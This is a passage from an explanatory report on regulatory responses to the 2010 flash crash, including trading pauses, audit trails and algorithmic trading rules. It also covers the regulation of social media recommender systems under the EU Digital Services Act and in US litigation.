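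At its lowest point the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. Most shares had returned to sensible prices by 3 pm, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The SEC (2010) noted the following month that none of the market-wide circuit breakers had triggered. The fall had stopped short of 10 per cent, and by 2.45 pm even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading.

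### The dispute over the cause

The joint report did not name the fund company, but the press soon identified it as Waddell & Reed, based in Kansas. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* had already described investigators' interest in a firm that did nothing but sell between 2.32 and 2.51 pm.

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, rejected the idea that this seller was to blame. Itргued that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the E-minis traded that day and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the sale itself, and that the seller was hedging a real $75 billion portfolio. The figures are correct but are weak evidence that the seller didn't cause the crash. The crash lasted minutes, so the seller's share of the whole day's trading has little bearing on it, and the algorithm was set to keep the seller's share of volume at about 9 per cent.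 Much of the other volume was high-frequency traders passing contracts to one another, so the seller's share of the net selling, which moves prices, was far larger.

High-frequency traders are the other main group blamed for the crash. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. They bought a little, sold it again quickly and never held much, just as on an ordinary day. So these firms did not start the crash or panic, but a habit of selling quickly that does no harm on a quiet day can make a fall steeper when there are few other buyers.

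A different paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen (2019), emphasises that trading was split among many venues. Normally, arbitrage traders buy futures when they are cheap compared with the matching shares, which spreads a large sale across both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen present evidence that this link broke down, so the futures market had to absorb the sale alone. Other researchers disagree about whether there was any warning in the data. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in 2011 that a measure of one-sided trading had been rising for hours before the crash, while Andersen and Bondarenko later found that it peaked only afterwards.

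CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said of the 2010 crash, "There was no one culprit." *Crash Cart* (Chilton 2010) attributes it to a combination of bad news from Europe, too few buyers, one very large automated sale, and traders who carried the shock from market to market. This seems about right, though it omits Navinder Sarao, a trader whom the authorities did not publicly name until 2015.

On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader. The US Justice Department had charged him with 22 criminal counts, according to the online reference work Encyclopedia.pub. Sarao was accused of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel to mislead other traders about supply and demand. On 6 May 2010 he had used software to keep thousands of E-mini sell orders close to the market price without letting them trade. American officials said these orders made up at least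 a fifth of all visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020.

Few researchers think that Sarao caused the crash by himself. He had spoofed on many other days without a crash, and he turned off the program a few minutes before the lowest point. The authorities took almost five years to charge him, even though all his E-mini orders went through one exchange, which kept detailed records and had questioned him about his orders before the crash. According to the CFTC, he was still spoofing in April 2015. Regulators already had the data but had not found the pattern in it when a tip from another trader started the case.

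### Pauses, risk checks and price bands

Regulators acted on the 2010 crash before they had settled its cause. They published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) 12 days after the crash. Two days later, the SEC's chair told the Senate that the agency was working with the exchanges on a way to pause trading in a single share when its price moved too far. Such a pause can stop a fall whether the seller is a pension fund, a criminal or a faulty program. The SEC approved the pauses on 10 June 2010, 35 days after the crash and almost four months before the final report.

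After the crash of 6 May 2010, a new rule required every US exchange to stop trading a share in the S&P 500 index for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The pause had to apply to all exchanges because on 6 May some had slowed trading while orders continued to flow to others. The rule began as a six-month trial, and by August 2011 the exchanges had extended it to almost all shares.

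A pause of this kind begins only after a bad trade. The first, on 16 June 2010, followed a mistaken trade in Washington Post shares, and other errors also shut down trading in perfectly healthy companies. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which the exchanges introduced in stages from April 2013 to 2014. It works by blocking trades outside a band around the recent average price:

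- For a large company whose shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, the band normally runs from $95 to $105. The band is wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares.
- Nobody can trade outside the band, so an order to sell at any price can't go through at one cent.
- If the price gets stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

In April 2013 the exchanges also tightened the market-wide circuit breakers, so that trading would stop if the S&P 500 fell by 7, 13 or 20 per cent. The index was down about 8.6 per cent at its lowest on 6 May 2010, so the new thresholds would have stopped trading that afternoon.

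The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China sent the Dow down almost 1,100 points within minutes of opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most of them affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 26 per cent at one point, although the index never fell much more than 5 per cent. Traders normally keep such a fund's price in line with its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper, but many of those holdings had not opened or had paused, so traders could not tell what the fund was worth. When a fund resumed trading, the rules sometimes set its new band around a badly wrong price, and it soon paused again.

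Encyclopedia.pub describes the post-2010 rules as inadequate to protect investors that day. That is fair for people who sold funds at the bottom, but the bands prevented a repeat of the worst failure of 2010, when shares in well-known companies sold for a cent. The bands also contributed to a new failure, and the SEC approved better procedures for restarting trading in January 2017, 17 months later.

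The best academic evidence is also mixed. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), by Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, compared shares whose trading had been paused with similar shares whose trading had not. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a sensible price, but afterwards prices moved more and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. So pauses do not seem to calm traders, which was one of the arguments for them. The market-wide breakers triggered on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and an industry working group that reviewed those days concluded that the breakers had worked as intended.

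On 3 November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires a broker's software to check every order before it reaches an exchange and block any that would exceed a customer's credit limit or that look like mistakes. The broker must also review these controls every year. Before the rule, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without checking them first. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that such "naked access" accounted for 38 per cent of US share trading.

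The SEC proposed the market access rule in January 2010, before the May crash, and adopted it about ten months later, 181 days after the crash. The crash therefore did not prompt it, but probably made the rule easier to adopt.

The rule did not prevent an accident at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Technicians had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers, and the eighth started running an old, unused program. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight made about four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million. Knight had received 97 automatic emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

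In October 2013, in its first case under the market access rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million and required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. That month, three years after the SEC adopted the rule, is a reasonable date for the start of effective oversight of brokers' order checks, because the SEC had by then examined a firm's trading controls and ordered changes. Nobody knows how many similar accidents the rule has prevented, since there is no public record of the orders that brokers block.

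### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Regulators found it much harder to see who was trading. In 2010 a single investor's orders might pass through several brokers and a dozen exchanges, each with separate records. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency had for decades sent brokers paper questionnaires known as blue sheets before making them electronic in the late 1980s. Settlements with regulators led to separate order-tracking systems for Nasdaq shares after 1996 and for options after 2000. Combining these records was slow and prone to error, which was one reason the final report on the flash crash took almost five months.

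The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail only 20 days after the 2010 crash, but almost every step after that was slow. The proposal was for a single database that would track every order in shares and options from when an investor placed it, through any change or cancellation, to the final trade.

| Date | Event | Time since 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2010 | SEC proposes the database | 20 days |
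| July 2012 | SEC orders the exchanges to plan it | 2 years 2 months |
| November 2016 | SEC approves their plan | 6 years 6 months |
| June 2020 | Brokers start reporting | 10 years 1 month |
| July 2024 | The exchanges declare it complete | 14 years 2 months |
| February 2025 | SEC lets brokers stop reporting the names of American investors | 14 years 9 months |
| July 2025 | A court strikes down the funding | 15 years 2 months |
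| November 2026 | SEC proposes to take over the database | 16 years 6 months |

The delay came partly from the SEC's decision to have the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, build the database. They had to design it together and share the cost, although many of them compete with one another. Their first contractor missed its deadlines, and they replaced it with a FINRA subsidiary in 2019.

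In 2024 the database took in 154 trillion records, more than ten times the roughly 14.6 trillion a year that the 2016 plan allowed for. The SEC had expected it to cost about $56 million a year to run, but the initial budget for 2025 was $248 million. Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chair in 2025, said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

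Regulators used the system before it was finished. SEC staff drew on it for their October 2021 report on the frenzied trading in GameStop shares that January, and FINRA was able to shut down its older order-tracking system in September 2021. But the database records trades and does not stop them, and most reports arrive the next morning. Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) therefore overstates what it can do by describing it as a tool to prevent flash crashes. The database also leaves out futures, so even a complete version in 2010 would have contained neither the fund company's E-mini sale nor Sarao's spoofing.

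Privacy was the other main dispute. Critics thought it reckless to collect the details of tens of millions of investors in one database that hackers might break into. In 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement to report social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, seven months after the exchanges had declared the system complete, it also dropped the requirement to report the names, addresses and birth years of American investors. An order of January 2026 made both changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal details they already held. Investigators who want a name must now use older sources, including the electronic blue sheet system, which dates from the 1980s. The critics had a good case, because a stolen copy of the original database would have been extremely damaging, but the changes removed much of the identifying information from a system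 that regulators built to show who traded what.

The lawsuits have mostly been about money. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that let exchanges pass their share of the database's cost on to brokers. The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, and Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, sued. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the formula as "arbitrary and capricious" but left the database running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court gave the SEC 60 days before the ruling took effect.

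In September 2025 the SEC then relaxed some of the system's requirements to save money. That December the company that runs the database for the exchanges proposed further cuts that would save $55 million to $73 million a year, according to the law firm Katten. The exchanges' 2026 budget for the system was about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

On 16 March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year funding formula for the Consolidated Audit Trail, under which the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the charge for each trade (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association sued over the formula eight days later. The association's president complained of an "Orwellian customer ID" for every investor (American Securities Association, *ASA, Citadel Securities File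 Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*).

Twelve Republican members of Congress went further and argued that the whole database is unlawful, because an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of such economic and political importance. The *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) puts the cost so far at $1 billion and quotes the SEC's admission that Congress never expressly authorised the system. The SEC relies on a 1975 law that lets it require exchanges to act jointly in running a national market. That law does cover joint regulation, but its stated aims are mostly efficient trading and fair competition, so the challengers have a serious argument. On 14 July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the new formula while the case continued. In a two-page order, the court said only that the challengers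 had not made the required showing, so the ruling is weak evidence of who will win.

The SEC began to reconsider the database in April 2026, when it asked the public in a concept release whether to change the database's purpose, scope, funding and security. On 20 November it proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run the database itself with money from Congress. Randall reports that the plan would save more than $100 million a year. Exchanges and brokers would continue to report much the same trading data, but to the SEC or an organisation it appoints. Citadel, Nasdaq and FINRA had all supported having Congress fund the database, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

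The plan would remove the fees at the centre of the lawsuit and make one agency responsible for the system. The database would also depend on Congress for funding each year, and some members of Congress want a court to abolish the database.

### Rules for the algorithms themselves

On 24 November 2015, five and a half years after the flash crash, the CFTC proposed rules for the trading software used in futures markets. Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, would have required trading firms to test their algorithms, limit the size and frequency of their orders, and be able to cancel them all at once. Many high-frequency firms would have had to register with the CFTC.

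The most disputed part of the CFTC's proposal would have required firms to keep the source code for every version of their algorithms and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that government computers were not safe from hackers. In 2016 the CFTC offered to require a vote of its commissioners before staff could see any code, but this did not satisfy the firms. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020. That December it adopted three general principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading but let the exchanges decide how.

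The CFTC argued that exchanges and firms had already improved their own controls. Some evidence supported this, since the five-second pause that ended the E-mini's fall in 2010 was the exchange's own safeguard, which no federal rule had required. But relying on those controls gave CFTC staff no routine way to inspect a trading algorithm before something went wrong.

The European Union did adopt rules for algorithmic trading. Germany passed its own law on high-frequency trading in 2013, and an EU directive known as MiFID II has applied since 3 January 2018, seven years and eight months after the flash crash. A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator, test the software and keep a "kill" function that cancels all its orders. Orders must carry a code that identifies the algorithm behind them. A regulator can demand a description of a firm's strategies, its trading limits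 and its test results at any time, even if nothing has gone wrong. This is less than the source code that the CFTC wanted. The EU's markets regulator reviewed the rules in 2021 and found no fundamental problems.

Britain kept the MiFID II rules when it left the EU, but they have not prevented every accident. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Several European share indexes dropped sharply for a few minutes. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million for its weak controls two years later, in May 2024.

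## Recommender systems in the European Union

Recommender systems, the software behind social media feeds, choose and rank what each user of a platform sees. Since 2018, EU financial regulators have been able to ask a trading firm at any time how its algorithms work. The EU gained a similar power over social media feeds only in August 2023, almost 17 years after Facebook launched its News Feed.

### How a feed ranks posts

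When someone opens a social media app, it may have thousands of posts to choose from. The software usually narrows these to a few hundred, then predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each one. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results to score each post, and puts the post with the highest score first.

Here are three invented posts, with predictions for an invented user called Marta. A like is worth one point.

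| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 3 | Score if a comment is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her cousin's holiday photos | 20% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| An argument about immigration | 5% | 4% | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| A local news report | 8% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Raising the weight moves the argument to the top of Marta's feed and her cousin's photos from first to last, although neither she nor the posts have changed.

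The system then learns from what Marta does. If she comments on the argument, even to complain about it, the system will predict that she is more likely to comment on similar posts. If that likelihood rises from 4 to 6 per cent, the next argument scores 0.95. A video app can learn in the same way from how many seconds she watches, without her pressing anything.

When Facebook redesigned its feed in 2018, it weighted a like at one point and a substantial comment at 30, according to internal documents that Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021.

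### Deployment, 2006 to 2018

Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006, when the site had about ten million users, most of them American students. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people watched for longer over those they only clicked on. The Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok abroad in 2017 and in August 2018 merged it with Musical.ly, an app already popular with European teenagers. TikTok's "For You" feed consists largely of videos by strangers, so it depends on ranking even more than Facebook does. TikTok now reports about 136 million monthly users in the EU.

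Regulators had little reason to examine News Feed in 2006, so measuring their response time from that year is somewhat unfair. Ignoring feeds was much harder to justify by 2012, because Facebook reached a billion users that autumn.

### The first evidence of harm

In February 2018 the *Guardian* published the work of Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer whose program followed YouTube's recommendations from one video to the next and repeatedly reached conspiracy theories and false stories. This is a reasonable date for the first documented harm, but the evidence was weak because it came from a program clicking on recommendations, not from what people watched. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) later tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans and found that people who watched extremist channels mostly subscribed to them already or arrived through links from elsewhere. Their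 data came from 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommendations, so Chaslot may still have been right about the earlier system.

The *Wall Street Journal* ran a similar test on TikTok in July 2021, using more than 100 automated accounts. One account lingered on sad videos, and after about 36 minutes of viewing, 93 per cent of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot.

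Facebook's own staff had found problems earlier. In a 2016 presentation, they attributed 64 per cent of all extremist group joins to the platform's recommendation tools, but the public learned of this only in 2020. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave thousands of internal documents to the press and American regulators, some of which concerned Europe. Facebook researchers reported in 2019 that a Polish political party had increased the negative share of its posts from about half to 80 per cent, and that the party blamed the 2018 redesign.

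The documents also covered the "angry" reaction, which Facebook had at first weighted five times as heavily as a like. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts that drew this reaction were unusually likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook cut the weight to zero in September 2020, and the *Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and were no less active. Facebook made the change voluntarily, so the improvement does not count as effective oversight.

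The best-known document, a slide from 2019, said Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The figure was also based on the girls' own reports, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from that of seeing friends' photographs.

### How far researchers have shown that ranking does harm

The largest published test of a chronological feed took place around the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues (2023), working with the platforms' owner, Meta, recruited 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. For three months, about half of them, chosen at random, saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy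 sources, but less abusive language on Facebook. The researchers found no significant change in how polarised people were or how much they knew about politics.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that switching off ranking for three months doesn't make adults less partisan, but weaker evidence that ranking is harmless. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, and so had a reason to write posts that would do well in them. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that during the experiment Facebook introduced emergency measures against misinformation, which cut the share of untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds by about a quarter. The experiment therefore compared unranked feeds with ranked feeds that contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

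Newer experiments have found effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days before the 2024 US election, so they did not need the platform's permission. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect. The change was small, but the researchers estimated that American attitudes normally take about three years to move that far.

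Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on several issues, while those who moved the other way did not change much. The ranked feed had led users to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the ranking stopped. If that is typical, experiments that switch ranking off, like the one in 2020, will miss much of the effect that ranking has already had.

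None of these experiments measured the effect on teenagers' mental health, which is what worries European regulators most. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in wellbeing, but the participants were adults and gave up the whole service. The platforms are much better placed to measure the effect on teenagers. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok had kept about 10 per cent of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok may therefore have the comparison data that outside researchers lack.

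### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, nine months before the press began publishing the Facebook documents. The EU adopted it in October 2022. The Commission enforces the strictest rules, which apply to services that about 10 per cent or more of the EU's population use each month (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The first group of these platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X, had to comply from 25 August 2023 (Maldita Tecnología, *The decisions that the European Commission is making to enforce the DSA*, 2024).

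An older EU regulation had required marketplaces and search engines to disclose how they ranked businesses since July 2020, but it was designed to protect the businesses. For people scrolling through a feed, the Digital Services Act is the first binding rule aimed at ranking. It came about five and a half years after Chaslot's findings (February 2018 to August 2023). The Act makes several demands of the largest platforms:

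- **Disclosure.** A platform must state the main parameters of its recommender in plain language and explain why some matter more than others. It need not publish the weights. Marta could learn that comments count for more than likes, but probably not whether they count three times as much or 15.
- **A feed without profiling.** Users must have at least one option that does not rely on a profile of them. This need not be chronological, and TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world.
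- **Risk assessment.** Every year the platform must assess how its service, including its recommender, could contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to users' mental health.
- **Mitigation.** It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found.

The platforms also pay for a yearly independent audit, and the Commission can demand internal data and explanations of their algorithms. On paper, these powers go well beyond those American regulators have over trading software.

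The risk assessments matter most for ranking, and a platform can reveal very little in one. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examines TikTok's assessment for 2025. TikTok acknowledged that watching many similar videos could harm people even if none of them broke its rules. Its main safeguard was "dispersion", software that avoids recommending too many such videos in a row, but TikTok did not say in the report how many were too many. It rated the remaining risk as medium, partly on the basis of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works.

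The profiling rule has produced at least one court order. In October 2025, in a case brought by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to stop switching them back when they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal. The order was provisional, applied only in the Netherlands, and did not require Meta to change how it ranked the default feed.

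### Proceedings against TikTok, Meta and X

The table combines the European Commission's published log of its enforcement actions with later announcements. It includes only findings about recommender systems.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023, extended 26 January 2026 | None by 24 July 2026 | None |
| TikTok | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 and 6 November 2026 | None |
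| Meta | 16 May 2024 | 10 July 2026 | None |

A preliminary finding resembles a formal accusation. The Commission tells the company which duties it appears to have breached and why. The company can then inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission still believes there was a breach, it can issue a non-compliance decision and a fine of up to 6 per cent of the company's annual worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It can instead accept legally binding promises from the company. The Act sets no deadline for finishing a case.

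In February 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of addictive design, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026).

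The July findings against Meta were similar. The Commission wants Instagram and Facebook to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make their recommenders less dependent on engagement, meaning clicks, comments and viewing time. Meta had already rejected an April finding about children under 13 on its services, while saying it would continue to engage constructively, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, describes the legal basis of the July findings as "contestable" and the findings themselves as largely strategic and symbolic. The Act does not mention infinite scroll, so the Commission has to derive these demands from the general duty to reduce risks. The broad wording of that duty also helps the Commission, which has to show that the company assessed the risk badly or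 did too little about it, not that a feed made any particular teenager ill.

The November findings against TikTok dealt most directly with the ranking itself. They concern the "rabbit hole effect", the Commission's term for a feed that recommends more of one kind of video the more a user interacts with it, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The same loop would bring Marta more arguments. Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. According to Martin, they concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official said the investigators had not needed to see the exact algorithm. TikTok rejected the findings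 as "fundamentally inaccurate", Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

Officials said that, to their knowledge, no regulator anywhere had taken this kind of action against an engagement-based recommender. However, China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022, and American juries have reached verdicts on the design of social media. The finding came in November 2026, five years and four months after the *Wall Street Journal*'s test in July 2021 and more than three years after the Act began to apply to TikTok.

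The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and less on signals such as viewing time. Some evidence supports this remedy. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for users with the posts those users said they wanted. Ranking by stated preference would have shown them fewer angry and hostile political posts, but might also have shown them more posts from their own political side.

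X has waited longest for a result. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2023 that covered risks from X's recommender, as datalawgy notes in *DSA tracker #7*. The Commission extended it in January 2026, partly to examine X's plan to rank posts using Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It also began investigating the sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that this scandal raises the question of whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

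The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The fine concerned blue checkmarks that anyone could buy, an inadequate archive of advertisements and poor access to data for researchers, not ranking. Two larger fines followed in 2026, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress, but both companies run online shops. Temu's case is somewhat relevant to feeds because the Commission fined it for a poor risk assessment. Temu has since agreed to examine whether its recommender helps to spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

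By early December 2026, the Commission had not made a final decision on the recommender of any social media platform. Its latest action, on 3 December, was another preliminary finding against Meta, about scam advertisements. In the three cases that ended in fines, the final decision came between 10 and 17 months after the preliminary finding. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's rabbit holes would come between September 2027 and April 2028, and TikTok could then challenge it in court.

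*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts five preliminary findings against TikTok with no far-reaching consequences so far, and argues that the Commission could already intervene. The Commission acted quickly on TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, which TikTok introduced in France and Spain in April 2024. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to order an immediate suspension. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and on 5 August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission therefore had effective oversight of the feature within four months of opening proceedings.

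The rewards were a few weeks old and TikTok could drop them with little loss, whereas the ranked feed is its main product. This is roughly what the Collingridge dilemma would predict. Politics may also have slowed the larger cases. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) attributes the slow pace partly to the law's complexity and also considers the role of geopolitics. The American government has repeatedly attacked the Act as unfair to American companies, though that would not explain the delay over TikTok, which is Chinese-owned.

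In September 2026 the Commission proposed another law, the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The Digital Services Act took 32 months from proposal to its first binding obligations for large platforms (December 2020 to August 2023). If the KIDS Act takes as long, it will apply from about May 2029.

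## Recommender systems in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States has no federal law on how social media companies rank posts. For most of the time since Facebook launched News Feed in 2006, people harmed by a feed could rarely sue over it. Britain's rules on children's feeds took effect in July 2025, two years after the EU's. China's rules on recommender systems were the earliest of the three, taking effect in March 2022, but the Chinese government wanted them partly to protect itself.

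### Section 230 and the argument about design

The American delay begins with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, ten years before News Feed launched. In 1995 a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that never removed anything might have been safer, and Congress wanted to end that perverse incentive. Section 230 bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts, so a person defamed by a user can sue the user but not the platform.

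Section 230 did not address posts that the platform itself recommends to people. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had recommended Hamas's posts. A federal appeals court in New York threw out the case, reasoning that arranging and recommending material is what publishers do. The Supreme Court heard a similar case about YouTube but decided it in 2023 without interpreting Section 230.

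Another appeals court disagreed in August 2024. TikTok had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died attempting it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. But if ranking is a company's own speech, platforms may be able to defend it under the First Amendment instead. The Supreme Court had said in July that the First Amendment protects at least some choices about what goes in a feed.

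Lawyers tried to avoid both defences by treating the app as a product with a dangerous design. This approach had worked in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash said a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. A court let them sue because the claim did not depend on what anyone had posted.

Feeds are a harder case. Suppose a girl spends every night watching videos about dieting. Section 230 stops her from suing the platform over the videos, but she might still sue over autoplay and the endless feed, since these work the same way whatever the videos show. Critics reply that nobody would stay up all night watching dull videos, so the harm depends on the content. This is a good objection to claims about ranking, because ranking only chooses content, but it is less convincing for autoplay or notifications in the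 middle of the night.

Judges have also split on the question. In November 2023 the federal judge in charge of hundreds of these cases ruled that Section 230 barred product-defect claims over endless feeds and engagement-driven algorithms, but not claims over defects such as weak parental controls. A month earlier Carolyn Kuhl, a California state judge, had let a broader negligence claim go ahead, and her court later held the first trial.

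### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM, or Kaley. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, that she had become addicted, and that this had made her mental health problems worse. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as the defendants.

The plaintiff's lawyers focused on infinite scroll and autoplay to avoid Section 230, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The companies' lawyers objected many times during the five-week trial that the questioning was moving into content. YouTube also argued that it was not a social media platform, and Meta argued that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

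On 25 March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so the jury could find against Meta even if Meta was right that mental health is complex. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The verdict concerned only one woman, so it is weak evidence about teenagers in general.

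MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that Judge Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. YouTube followed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a higher court may have to decide whether the design argument avoids Section 230.

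The verdict came in March 2026, 19 and a half years after News Feed launched in September 2006. The jury applied ordinary negligence law, which is much older than social media, so the case partly supports Dickinson's view that existing law can usually deal with new technology. But another existing law, Section 230, was a large part of the reason the verdict took so long.

The verdict also did not require either company to change any features of its product, and $6 million is roughly what Meta takes in every 15 minutes. The prospect of thousands more verdicts might persuade the companies to redesign their apps, but it might equally persuade them to settle. In May 2026 Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal case brought by a school district, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. The next such trial is due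 in January 2027.

### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

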